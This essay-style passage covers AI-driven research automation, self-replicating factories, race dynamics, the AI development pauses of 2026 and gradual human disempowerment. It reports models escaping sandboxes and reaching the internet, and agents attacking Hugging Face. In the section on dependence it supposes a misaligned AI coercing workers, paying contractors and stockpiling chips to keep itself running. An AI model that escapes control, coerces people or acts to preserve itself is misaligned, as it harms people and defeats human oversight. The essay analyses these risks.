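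Some researchers suspect that a system can keep improving itself only if it can simulate its own workings well enough to find its faults. They prove that an idealised, self-contained program able to rewrite every part of itself must carry a description of itself, much like the tape in von Neumann's self-reproducing machine. That real models need anything similar is a conjecture. Even if they do, it may not matter much in practice, because an AI company is not a self-contained program. An agent there can work on the next model with the same code, tests and computers as the human staff, who build models without being able to simulate their own brains.

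Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that several companies are pursuing AI that improves itself with little or no human help, and that in September 2026 OpenAI published an update on its attempt to automate research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published figures the same month. It rates its research and development work on a scale from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, with no human involvement. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the levels in between. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

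According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic put 26% of the work at level 4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above. None was at level 5, where an AI system would identify a problem, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without human involvement.

This is a steep rise in six months, but it comes from a company rating its own work using internal records such as Slack messages. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast research advances. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives one reason the two can differ. As Claude wrote more code at Anthropic, the people reviewing it became the bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one part of a process saves at most the time that part used to take.

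For example, suppose the tasks that fill 26% of staff time at a laboratory came to take no time, and everything else took as long as before. The staff would do about 35% more work in a year, because 1 divided by 0.74 is about 1.35. If the figure were 90%, they would do ten times as much work as before. Anthropic's actual gain could be larger than 35%, because its staff also use AI for most of the remaining work, or smaller, because they have to spend time checking what it produces.

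Even a better chip design still has to be manufactured. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic has described a future in which progress stalls because energy or chips run short. The company considers this unlikely because it has seen no sign of a slowdown so far. If it did happen, machines could not overcome the shortage with better software alone, and would need to make physical things.

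### What a factory needs to build itself

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study team examined how a factory could make another factory from raw materials. They chose the Moon as the site because human workers would be extremely expensive there. A spacecraft would land 100 tons of machinery, which the team called a seed. Some robots would melt lunar soil into slabs for a floor, and others would dig up soil for a chemical plant to separate into its elements. Other machines would cast and cut parts, and robots would assemble them. A roof of solar cells weighing about 22 tons would supply power.

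The seed would take a year to unpack and then produce its own weight in machinery every year. With simple doubling, there would be the equivalent of 512 seeds after ten working years. If all the machines worked together on each new seed, there would be more than 12,000, because each one would be finished sooner and could then help build the next. The team stressed that its weight and power figures were crude estimates, meant only to show that the idea was possible in principle.

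The team's main worry was closure, the share of a machine system's needs that it can supply without people. The factory has to handle materials in every way that its construction requires, generate enough energy, and control the whole process. It also has to make enough of every kind of part, and make them fast enough. A factory that can make all its parts, but makes bearings more slowly than they wear out, will eventually stop.

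A factory that cannot make ball bearings needs a machine to make them, and that machine may have parts the factory cannot make either. The list of parts the factory must make stops growing only if each part adds, on average, less than one new part. If a factory has 1,000 different parts and each requires half a new part on average, the list grows by 500, then by 250 and so on, and never exceeds 2,000. At an average of 0.9 the limit is 10,000, and at 1 there is no limit.

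Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had concluded that some factories could reach 90 to 96% closure, meaning they could make that share of what they needed, though these factories did not have to copy themselves. Engineers called the rest, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, "vitamin parts" because a factory would need them only in small amounts.

The last few per cent are hard to achieve partly because some elements are rare in lunar soil. The team calculated how much soil the factory must process for each element by dividing the element's share of the finished machine by its share of the soil, and then by the fraction the chemical plant recovers, which they assumed to be 93%. Lunar soil is 6.8% aluminium, so a machine that is 10% aluminium would need about 1.6 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine. Copper makes up only about 14 parts per million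 of the soil, so a machine that is 1% copper would need about 750 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine.

With all three of the material lists that the team tried, a factory could reach 90% closure by processing at most 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. Full closure took 45 kilograms for a factory designed around 18 elements and almost 3,000 for one that used the 84 elements in a list based on American industry. The team concluded that it might be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95% and send the rest from Earth.

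These percentages make a factory look more independent than it is. Vitamin parts weigh little, but a factory cannot reproduce without them. Microelectronics are also the parts AI can least do without. A machine economy that made all its own steel, glass and concrete but no chips would have high closure by weight, but its AI would run only until its existing chips failed.

### Robots and repair

The NASA team also considered letting operators on Earth control the factory, or having people live in it and help it reproduce, and remarked that "manned machine economies can also self-replicate". The industrial economy on Earth already does this, since its machines and workers together make all the machines it uses. AI could take over more and more of the planning and control now done by people, but replacing their manual work would also require robots.

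Robots have been helping to make robots for decades. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a factory planned by the Japanese company FANUC, in which robots would build other robots with almost no human intervention. The company expected to produce about $70 million worth of equipment in the first year with 100 supervisory staff, and $300 million worth a year with 200 staff after five years. This was less than a tenth of the staff an ordinary machine factory would need for the same output. A more ambitious Japanese government study from the 1970s proposed a factory in which a crew of ten would replace about 750 workers.

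Both were only plans, and both kept some people. More importantly, a factory that buys its steel, motors, chips and electricity relies on things it doesn't make, like von Neumann's machine in its sea of parts. It can replace nearly all of its own workers and still depend on its suppliers' workers. Judging how far machines could do without people would therefore mean following every supply chain back to the mine and counting the drivers, electricians and engineers along the way.

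Repair will probably be among the last jobs that machines take over, because breakdowns differ and often happen in awkward places. In the NASA design, the mobile robots that were to assemble and repair the factory made up about 4% of its weight, but the team expected them to need about a quarter of its computing capacity. Computing capacity has grown enormously since 1980, so this is less of an obstacle now. But a robot that can fix a pump also needs suitable hands and spare parts, and it will need repairs itself.

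Freitas and Gilbreath's volume describes the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy as unknown. It could be a single large industrial site if engineers found designs with few elements and simple parts. If it had to include today's chip industry and all its suppliers, it would be closer to the size of the world economy.

### How much the last few per cent matter

If machines take over most of the work but not all of it, the amount of work people can do still limits total output. Suppose people can supply at most *H* of essential work, and machines do a share *c* of all the work that goes into total output. People do the remaining share, 1 − *c*, so output cannot exceed *H*/(1 − *c*). The limit is *H* without machines, 2*H* if machines do half the work, 10*H* if they do 90%, and 100*H* if they do 99%.

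Anthropic's forecasts fit this pattern. In another of the futures that The Decoder describes, people still set the direction, and a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Machines would then do 99% or 99.9% of the work. Under the Japanese plan for a crew of ten, machines would have done almost 99% of what the 750 workers did.

An economy could therefore look almost fully automated and still depend completely on people. At 99% automation, it could produce a hundred times as much as people could alone. Yet if the remaining workers stopped, output would fall to zero once stocks ran out, and if a tenth of them stopped, it would fall by a tenth. This holds only if their work is essential and machines cannot learn to do it in the meantime.

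The formula also shows why dependence may not last. Raising the machines' share from 50% to 60% lifts the limit from 2*H* to 2.5*H*, but raising it from 99% to 99.9% lifts it from 100*H* to 1,000*H*. So the fewer jobs people have left, the more the owners of the machines gain by automating another one. The high cost of full closure reduces this incentive. Hiring a technician on the Moon is very expensive, but on Earth it may stay cheaper for a long time than building a machine for the last few repairs.

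### Whether dependence on people protects them

Human history gives little support for Butler's hope that machines would be kind to people because they needed them. Plantation owners in the American South depended on the work of enslaved people, yet they treated them brutally and got the work by force. Machines that controlled food deliveries or the electricity supply could likewise make technicians work by threatening to cut them off, especially since people would by then depend on the machines at least as much as the machines depended on people.

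Force may not be necessary, because people do most jobs for money. An AI system with a bank account could order repairs through an ordinary contractor. The technician would receive an address and a list of parts, as with any other job, and would have no particular reason to ask who had placed the order. Obtaining money was one of the things models did best in the AI Security Institute's simplified tests. People might collectively want to withhold their work from such a system, but each technician would only be deciding whether to accept a single paid repair.

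Machines' dependence on people also protects only those whose work the machines need. If one person in a hundred could do all the essential work, a system whose only goal was its own upkeep would have no reason to look after the other ninety-nine. Even the people it did look after might have no say, like Butler's well-kept horse. If people lost control gradually, they could still do every repair in every data centre and have no influence over what the computers there decide.

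Needing people would restrain a machine only if it planned far enough ahead. A system that wanted to exist in fifty years would have reason not to kill the engineers who make its chips, at least until it could replace them. But a misaligned agent whose goal ends next week loses nothing if the chip factories close next year. This dependence protects people better against a patient machine that wants to rule than against a short-sighted one that does great damage.

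People's power over a machine that depends on them would also vary with what they supply. Chips are small and last for years, so a system could stockpile them and keep running long after people stopped making new ones. Storing enough electricity to run for years would be much harder. If people cut the power to a data centre, it stops once its batteries and generator fuel run out, unless the machines have their own power supply.

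## Whether people can refuse or halt a technology

People who can cut the power to a data centre still have to decide to do it, and some writers doubt that a modern society can decide to stop any technology that works. These writers lean towards technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. If they are right, people do not choose how powerful machines become and cannot choose to halt their development.

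### Ellul and Winner

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave this view its most sweeping form in *La Technique* (1954; translated as *The Technological Society*). He used "technique" to mean all methods rationally developed for efficiency, including filing systems and advertising campaigns as well as machines. He thought efficiency had replaced choice. Once engineers show that one method gets more done than another, a manager who keeps the slower one has to justify it, and eventually loses the argument or the business. Ellul also thought technique grows without a plan. Thousands of people each make small improvements, which create problems that require more technique. For example, a city that fills with cars needs traffic lights, then a traffic department, then software to run the lights.

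However, efficiency depends on what people want. A car may be the fastest way across a city, but a bicycle uses less energy and road space. Somebody has to choose what to measure, and people fight over that choice in elections and in court. Ellul himself did not think the outcome was certain, and wrote in his foreword to the American edition that people could still change course if enough of them became aware of the danger.

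The American political theorist Langdon Winner examined how the process might work in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). His main idea is reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to fit the means they already have. A large organisation that has spent years building a system tends to look for goals that suit it. According to Winner, the organisation gains control of its markets, influences the officials who are supposed to regulate it, and encourages the needs that it serves. When its old mission runs out it looks for another, and it may discover or create a crisis to justify expanding. After the Moon landings, for example, NASA had rockets, launch sites and trained staff and needed something for them to do.

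Every step in this account is the work of managers, lobbyists and officials who gain from it. The account therefore does not need to assume that technology has a will of its own to explain why a technology is hard to stop. Winner also suggested a remedy he called epistemological Luddism, in which people would deliberately disconnect a system for a while to learn how much they had come to depend on it and whether they wanted it back.

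### Joy, Kaczynski and the drift into dependence

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought these worries to a wide audience. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) quotes a long passage that had disturbed him when he read it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He learned only when he turned the page that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. Joy considered Kaczynski's acts murderous and criminally insane but saw some merit in the passage's reasoning.

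The passage assumes that machines can do everything better than people. Kaczynski thought people would let machines make more decisions because the results were better, and he did not expect people to hand over power deliberately or machines to seize it. As society grew more complex, the decisions needed to keep it running would become too difficult for any human, leaving people with "no practical choice but to accept all of the machines' decisions". They could not switch the machines off, since doing so would amount to suicide. If people did keep control, he expected a tiny elite to hold it and to no longer need anyone else's work.

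The first half of this argument resembles the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues described 25 years later. The argument is weakest where it claims that people could not turn the machines off. Turning everything off overnight could be fatal, as destroying every machine in Butler's Britain would have been, but people can also withdraw from a system over ten or twenty years while they rebuild what it replaced. Kaczynski's argument rules this out only if nobody keeps the skills to rebuild. When Joy raised the idea of people merging with machines with the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Getting used to the changes gradually could be a comfort, or it could be why nobody refuses in time.

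Joy feared robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology most, because their products could copy themselves. He called for "relinquishment", or giving up some lines of research altogether. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that these developments were inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead.

Joy's own argument makes his remedy look difficult. He thought the new technologies would need only knowledge and that companies would develop them for profit, whereas nuclear weapons had needed rare materials and large, secret facilities. But he was wrong about some of this. He thought molecular "assemblers", machines that build things atom by atom, were quite likely within 20 years, and nobody has made one. The most advanced AI also resembles nuclear weapons more than he expected, because training it takes enormous data centres that only a few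 companies and states can afford. That makes it easier to see who is building it, at least until somebody copies the finished model.

### What the critics of determinism showed

Sociologists of technology had already attacked the idea that technology follows an inner logic. In a 1984 paper on the "social construction" of technology, Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker examined how the bicycle got its present form. In the 1870s athletic young men rode bicycles with a huge front wheel for the speed and the danger, while many women and older men thought the same machine unsafe. Makers tried many designs, and the low bicycle with two equal wheels became standard only after years of argument over what a bicycle was for. The air-filled tyre began as a way to reduce vibration. Sporting riders did not care about vibration, and they laughed at the tyre until it started winning races.

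So people had a say in what kind of bicycle they got, but it is less clear that they could have chosen to have none. The military historian Alex Roland has argued that people can refuse a technology, using an image that goes back to the medievalist Lynn White, in which a new technology opens a door but people may decline to go through it. The point matters in his own field, because *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) warns that military historians can slip into deterministic explanations without noticing.

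The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed in 2015 that both sides could be right at different scales. Someone who studies one workshop for five years sees people making many choices, while someone who studies all the world's armies over three centuries sees nearly all of them acquire guns. Dafoe attributed the large-scale pattern to economic and military competition. A society can refuse an advantageous technology, but it risks losing markets or wars to societies that accept it. Eventually, most of the societies left are ones that adopted it.

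Guns became much less important in Japan after the Tokugawa shoguns ended its civil wars in the early 1600s, though historians dispute how far the Japanese gave them up. The country had little to fear from outside until American steam warships arrived in 1853, and its rulers then hurried to buy modern weapons. Milner and Solstad argue more generally in *Technological Change and the International System* that countries adopt new technology to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion, so how fast they adopt it depends partly on how much they compete with one another.

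### The race as a game

The simplest model of such competition has two developers, A and B, who each choose whether to pause or continue. The numbers below are invented. A's result comes first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If side B pauses, side A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 2 by continuing and 1 by pausing. A does better by continuing in both cases, and so does B. So both continue and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises do not help, because each side would gain by breaking its promise whether or not it trusted the other.

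If a fine, a lawsuit or a loss of customers reduces the lone continuer's result from 4 to 2, A does better to pause when B pauses, since 3 is more than 2. Pausing together is then stable, meaning neither side gains by leaving the agreement. But continuing together is also stable, because whoever pauses alone still gets only 1. The outcome depends on how much each side trusts the other to pause. If A thinks B will pause with probability *p*, pausing gives A an average of 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, while continuing gives 2 whatever B does. A should therefore pause only if *p* is more than one half.

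Trust becomes harder when there are more developers. If a company has five rivals, and a pause works only if all of them join, the company must think each one about 87% likely to join for the pause to have an even chance of working, because 0.87 to the fifth power is about one half.

Fear of a disaster can also give one side a reason to pause if it expects the other to pause. In the first table, we can add a chance *d*, whenever either side continues, of a disaster that leaves both with 0. If B pauses, A now gets an average of 4(1 − *d*) by continuing, which is less than the 3 it gets by pausing once *d* exceeds 25%. If the disaster counts as −96 instead of 0, a chance of just over 1% is enough. But if B continues, A does better to continue too, however bad the disaster, because in this model A's pausing would not make it less likely. A company could therefore believe that the race might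 kill everyone and still see no point in dropping out alone. Pausing alone would make sense only if it reduced the danger by enough, for example by slowing the rival down too.

Real races have many rounds, which makes cooperation easier. Two developers could agree to pause for as long as the other does, and to resume development for good if the other cheats. With the numbers in the first table, neither gains by cheating if the chance of another round is at least 50% and cheating is discovered after one round. If discovery takes three rounds, the chance has to be at least 79%. Inspectors who detect cheating quickly therefore make an agreement easier to keep. But if the first developer to reach some level of AI wins everything, there are no later rounds in which to punish a cheat.

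### Weapons, embryos and reactors

The atomic bomb is the usual example of a race nobody could stop. American physicists began work on it because they feared Hitler would get one first. As Joy recounts, some of them thought the work should perhaps end after Germany's defeat in 1945, but the first test was nearly ready and Robert Oppenheimer argued for continuing. Joy attributes the decision to continue to momentum. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, but the United Nations never adopted it, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Winner's reverse adaptation fits the summer of 1945, when work continued even though the enemy who had justified the bomb was gone. The years that followed are closer to the first version of the game.

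Countries did formally agree to give up biological weapons. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, before any treaty required it. His advisers saw little military use for germs in a country with nuclear weapons, so the United States had little to gain by continuing alone. A 1972 treaty banned biological weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, one of the programme's leaders, said after he moved to the United States that he had been convinced the Americans were cheating too. A joint pause would have been stable, as in the second version of the game, but it failed because one side did not believe the other had paused.

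People have mostly refrained from creating gene-edited babies. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Many countries already prohibited the practice. A rival country gains little in the short run from a few edited babies, and parents who want to avoid an inherited disease can often have their embryos tested instead.

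Nuclear power shows that people can refuse even a finished machine. Austria built a reactor at Zwentendorf but never switched it on, because a narrow majority voted against it in a 1978 referendum. Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023. Other countries kept building reactors, so these refusals did not end the technology. But refusing did not leave Austria or Germany defenceless, and both could buy electricity from their neighbours.

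People have evidently been able to refuse a technology when rivals who adopted it gained little. This supports Dafoe's view better than that of Ellul, who would have expected the more efficient method to win everywhere. It also suggests that AI will be harder to halt, because whoever continues developing it stands to make large military and commercial gains.

### Companies that paused in 2026

In the first version of the game, no company should pause alone. Anthropic seemed to accept this logic in February 2026, when it rewrote its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

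Yet within months companies were pausing training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had halted frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. The company stopped part of its training for two weeks and restarted its largest planned run on 28 August. In September it delayed training its most powerful models after another model got around security measures and reached the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the mood that August to a yellow flag in motor racing, when all drivers slow down and nobody may overtake. Siegler acknowledged that the comparison was flawed because the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

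Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, then argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the whole industry should slow down. An open letter had already used the phrase "pacing the frontier" as its title. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face in July. He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now he believes that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

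His plan has three steps, each dealing with a different obstacle in the game. First, independent evaluators would work inside every leading company with employee-level access, which would make cheating easier to detect. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match that commitment, while Elon Musk backed the essay but thought research was unlikely to slow.

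On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. No incident had prompted the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continued and would recover some of the lost time. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market less than two weeks earlier, so it could bear the cost more easily than most.

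Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for the law he wants, and that he presents Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic would thus accept a longer wait if everyone had to wait than it has adopted alone, much as the game predicts.

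OpenAI described the same difficulty that day in *People must remain in control of the future*, writing that its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage and that it had made such decisions without knowing what standards its rivals applied. These pauses are still evidence against strict determinism, because two companies stopped profitable work when no law made them. But they stopped only for weeks, and both were ahead of the field. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, doubts that other companies can catch up with them. A delay that let a rival take the lead would be a harder test.

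### Agreements between companies

Companies might pause for longer if they could do so together. Lawfare quotes one leading developer as expecting to slow down or temporarily pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. OpenAI's charter, cited in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), goes further in one respect by promising to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project comes close to building AI with general human-level abilities before OpenAI does.

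*Coordinated Pausing* describes four ways for developers to pause together when tests find dangerous abilities in a model. They could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree in advance on the conditions for pausing, or have one auditor test all their models and pause together if any model failed. The fourth option is a law requiring both the tests and the pause. The pauses of 2026 were closest to the first option, which does least to reassure a company that its rivals will stop too.

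Competition law is an obstacle to the two versions that depend on private agreement. Companies that agree to hold back products can look like a cartel, whatever their motive, and fear of prosecution may discourage even lawful cooperation. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support. A legal duty to pause would remove most of this problem, because the companies would be obeying the law rather than a private agreement.

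Inspection is also difficult. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the promised full access, partly to protect trade secrets. An evaluator who cannot see the secret projects cannot assure a rival that none of them breaks the agreement.

### Governments and the race with China

The two most important governments, those of the United States and China, have talked mainly about winning. President Trump responded to the September essay by saying "whoever wins AI wins", as The Tribune's *TechTonic* reports. If he is right, the loser will have no later chance to catch up, and the case for restraint is at its weakest. Alberto reports that the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The newspaper had some grounds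 for suspicion, because Amodei wanted China to cooperate on safety while the United States kept restricting chip exports. Those restrictions may preserve a lead that would let the United States pause without falling behind, but they also give China a reason to doubt that a joint slowdown would be fair.

Neither government dismissed the danger completely. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* notes that Chinese leader Xi Jinping had warned in July that AI must not escape human control, and that Trump accepted a need for some regulation. In late September the two countries agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. Such a channel can build trust by letting each side check the other's account of an accident. But it does not reduce what either side would gain by racing ahead, so by itself it cannot turn the first version of the game into the second.

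The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, has a similar limit. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Amodei now says self-regulation is not enough and wants a law that would let regulators block the training or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Such a law would reduce what a company gains by continuing when others stop, though only for companies it covers. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that critics find his plan too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

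Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not win the AI race, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Only the first reason depends on the race. Thezvi asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. The game assumes that he would, since both sides prefer pausing together to continuing together. If AI developers would rather continue even without rivals, inspections and treaties cannot bring about a halt, because they only make a joint pause possible and the developers do not want one.

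## How people could lose influence by handing over work and decisions

Kulveit and colleagues argue that millions of choices by people and organisations to use AI could add up to a permanent loss of human influence, even if every machine did what its owner asked. Each choice can be unimportant on its own, such as a hospital letting software draw up the staff rota or a bank letting it answer letters.

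### Why institutions serve people

People influence institutions on purpose when they vote, go to court or shop elsewhere. They also have influence simply because institutions cannot run without them, and much of Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on this. A company needs staff and customers. A newspaper needs writers, and readers who believe it, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers who follow orders. In October 1989 the East German government had enough weapons to stop the roughly 70,000 people who marched against it in Leipzig, but its forces did not shoot, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

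AI could replace these contributions one at a time. Firms that automate their accounts departments no longer need accountants, and competitors that don't automate may lose business to them. As wages shrink, firms earn less from ordinary households and more from one another and from the owners of machines, so they have less reason to make what households want. In culture, AI systems write more of what people read and keep more people company, and an idea can spread because recommendation systems favour it, whether or not it benefits anyone. A state with automated offices, police and armed forces would no longer have to worry about officials resigning or soldiers disobeying.

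These changes reinforce one another. Firms that depend less on workers can spend their profits on lobbying for looser rules and on media that favour them. A government that gets most of its revenue from those firms has reason to agree. Once most people rely on AI every day, a politician who wants to restrict it may sound eccentric. People normally use one institution to correct another, as when they elect a government that regulates polluting factories. That remedy fails if people are losing influence over the economy, culture and the state at the same time.

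Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live better than ever while their share of wealth and influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they lose so much that they struggle to get food and housing. Neither has to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain their lost influence. An occupied country, for instance, has little say in its own government but may regain its independence.

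*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions the starting assumption that civilisation is still organised around human flourishing, and asks how anyone would measure this. If institutions already serve people badly, AI would only speed up an older trend, and protecting today's arrangements would achieve little. Kulveit and colleagues can accept much of this objection, because their argument requires only that institutions serve people better when they need people than when they do not.

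Handing over a decision is not always a loss either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, argues that deferring to an AI system is harmful only when it leaves someone with a distorted picture of reality or leads them to judgements and actions that do not reflect their own values. The study also predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI agents working alone. In that case, the first people to lose influence would lose it to other people, as Butler expected when he compared machines to limbs that only the rich could afford.

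### An illustration with taxes

The effect on a government can be large even if nobody becomes poorer at first. The figures below are invented for a case in which tax rates stay the same and workers own no capital, such as machines, buildings or shares.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 (60%) | 15 (5%) |
| Income from capital | 40 | 285 |
| Tax on wages at 30% | 18 | 4.5 |
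| Tax on capital income at 15% | 6 | 42.75 |
| Workers' share of tax revenue | 75% | 9.5% |

The government's revenue almost doubles, from 24 to 47.25, while the share that comes from workers falls from three quarters to less than a tenth. After the change, the government could lose its workers' taxes with little effect, whereas before it would have gone bankrupt within months.

Workers' wages after tax fall from 42 to 10.5. The government could make up the difference by paying them 31.5, but this would take two thirds of its revenue and leave 15.75 for everything else, compared with 24 before. Raising the tax on capital income from 15% to about 18% would cover that shortfall. The government could therefore keep workers as well off as they were cheaply, and they would then be disempowered only in the relative sense. If it paid them nothing, they would lose three quarters of their income while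 the economy tripled in size.

However, a government would have to want to do this after it had stopped needing workers. *Position* (2026) proposes taxing AI use by the token, the small unit of text that language models process. It therefore urges governments to pass the tax while they still have a reason to care what workers think.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how the same change would affect rivalry between countries. A country's power used to depend partly on the size of its population. Capable AI agents would in effect turn capital into labour, so power would depend more on how many AI chips a country has and how good its AI is. Governments' military and economic reasons for wanting healthy and educated citizens would weaken.

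### What happens in states that live on oil

Some governments, which political scientists call rentier states, already get most of their money from oil, gas or minerals rather than from their citizens' work. *Position* uses them as a warning and names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which the World Bank classes as high-income countries and whose governments have spent oil money on public jobs, subsidies and free health care. But Saudis lack a say in government, since the kingdom has never held a national election. Their situation is closer to relative than to absolute disempowerment.

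Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) and found that those which relied on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. His explanations included that people demand less accountability from a government that taxes lightly and spends generously, and that oil money pays for the police. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the finding in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed individual countries over long periods, some from as early as 1800, and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make a country less democratic. Many oil states may have been autocracies for other reasons before they found oil. Norway was a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one.

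Taxes seem to affect what people ask of a government. *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Jonathan Weigel, 2020) describes an experiment in a large Congolese city, where the authorities collected property tax only in randomly chosen neighbourhoods. The share of people who went to public meetings with the government or sent in an evaluation of its work was about five percentage points higher in the taxed neighbourhoods, although most households there had not paid. The experiment shows that people demand more when a government tries to tax them, but not whether they would demand less if it stopped. Voters used to being heard might well demand just as much.

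Comparing an automated state to an oil state understates the danger, because an oil state still has to pay soldiers, policemen and clerks, and any of them can change sides. If machines did those jobs as well, a ruler would need almost nobody's cooperation. For a country that is already a democracy, though, Norway is a better guide than Saudi Arabia. Its example suggests that a country has a better chance of keeping strong institutions if it sets them up before the money arrives.

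### What votes and ownership could preserve

People who lose their jobs can still vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents to act through, and considers the objection that this would speed up gradual disempowerment. It answers that people would keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. It adds that taxing AI may do less economic damage than taxing people, because people work less when they keep less of their pay, while an AI system may have no preference for leisure.

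Pensioners are good evidence for this view. They do little paid work and as a group cost the state far more than they contribute, yet politicians in rich democracies are notoriously afraid to cut their pensions because pensioners vote in large numbers. But workers also have reasons to protect pensions, since many have retired parents and most expect to retire one day. If almost nobody worked, people would have no such allies with economic power.

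Elections also need voters who can find out what is going on and officials who can hear them. *Sociopolitical risks of AI* gives the example of a public agency that receives a million coherent submissions, all within the rules and all written by AI. People can still write to the agency, but its staff can no longer tell which submissions come from people with something at stake. This could happen even if each AI system did exactly what its user wanted.

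Ownership would also help. In the tax example, workers could replace the 45 they lost in pre-tax wages by owning about 16% of the capital. Alaska does something similar on a small scale by putting part of its oil revenue into a fund, which has paid every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut the payment by about half because of a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. In 2018 Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising to restore the full dividend. Residents had no guaranteed right to the full payment, so their power to restore it depended on their votes.

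People can also earn income from shares without having control over the company. A household with a pension fund owns a small part of hundreds of firms but makes no decisions in any of them. If owners let AI systems vote their shares and choose their investments, they would be handing over those decisions too.

### Measuring who can still decide

Until recently, nobody had a good way to measure this loss of influence. At RAND, an American research institute, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) proposed one in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They took the measure from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions.

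Their model assumes that any collective decision can be described by listing its decisive coalitions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a choice when they agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive. AI systems can belong to coalitions just as people can. Human agency in this model depends on who can decide, so a group could lose agency even if the decisions turned out well.

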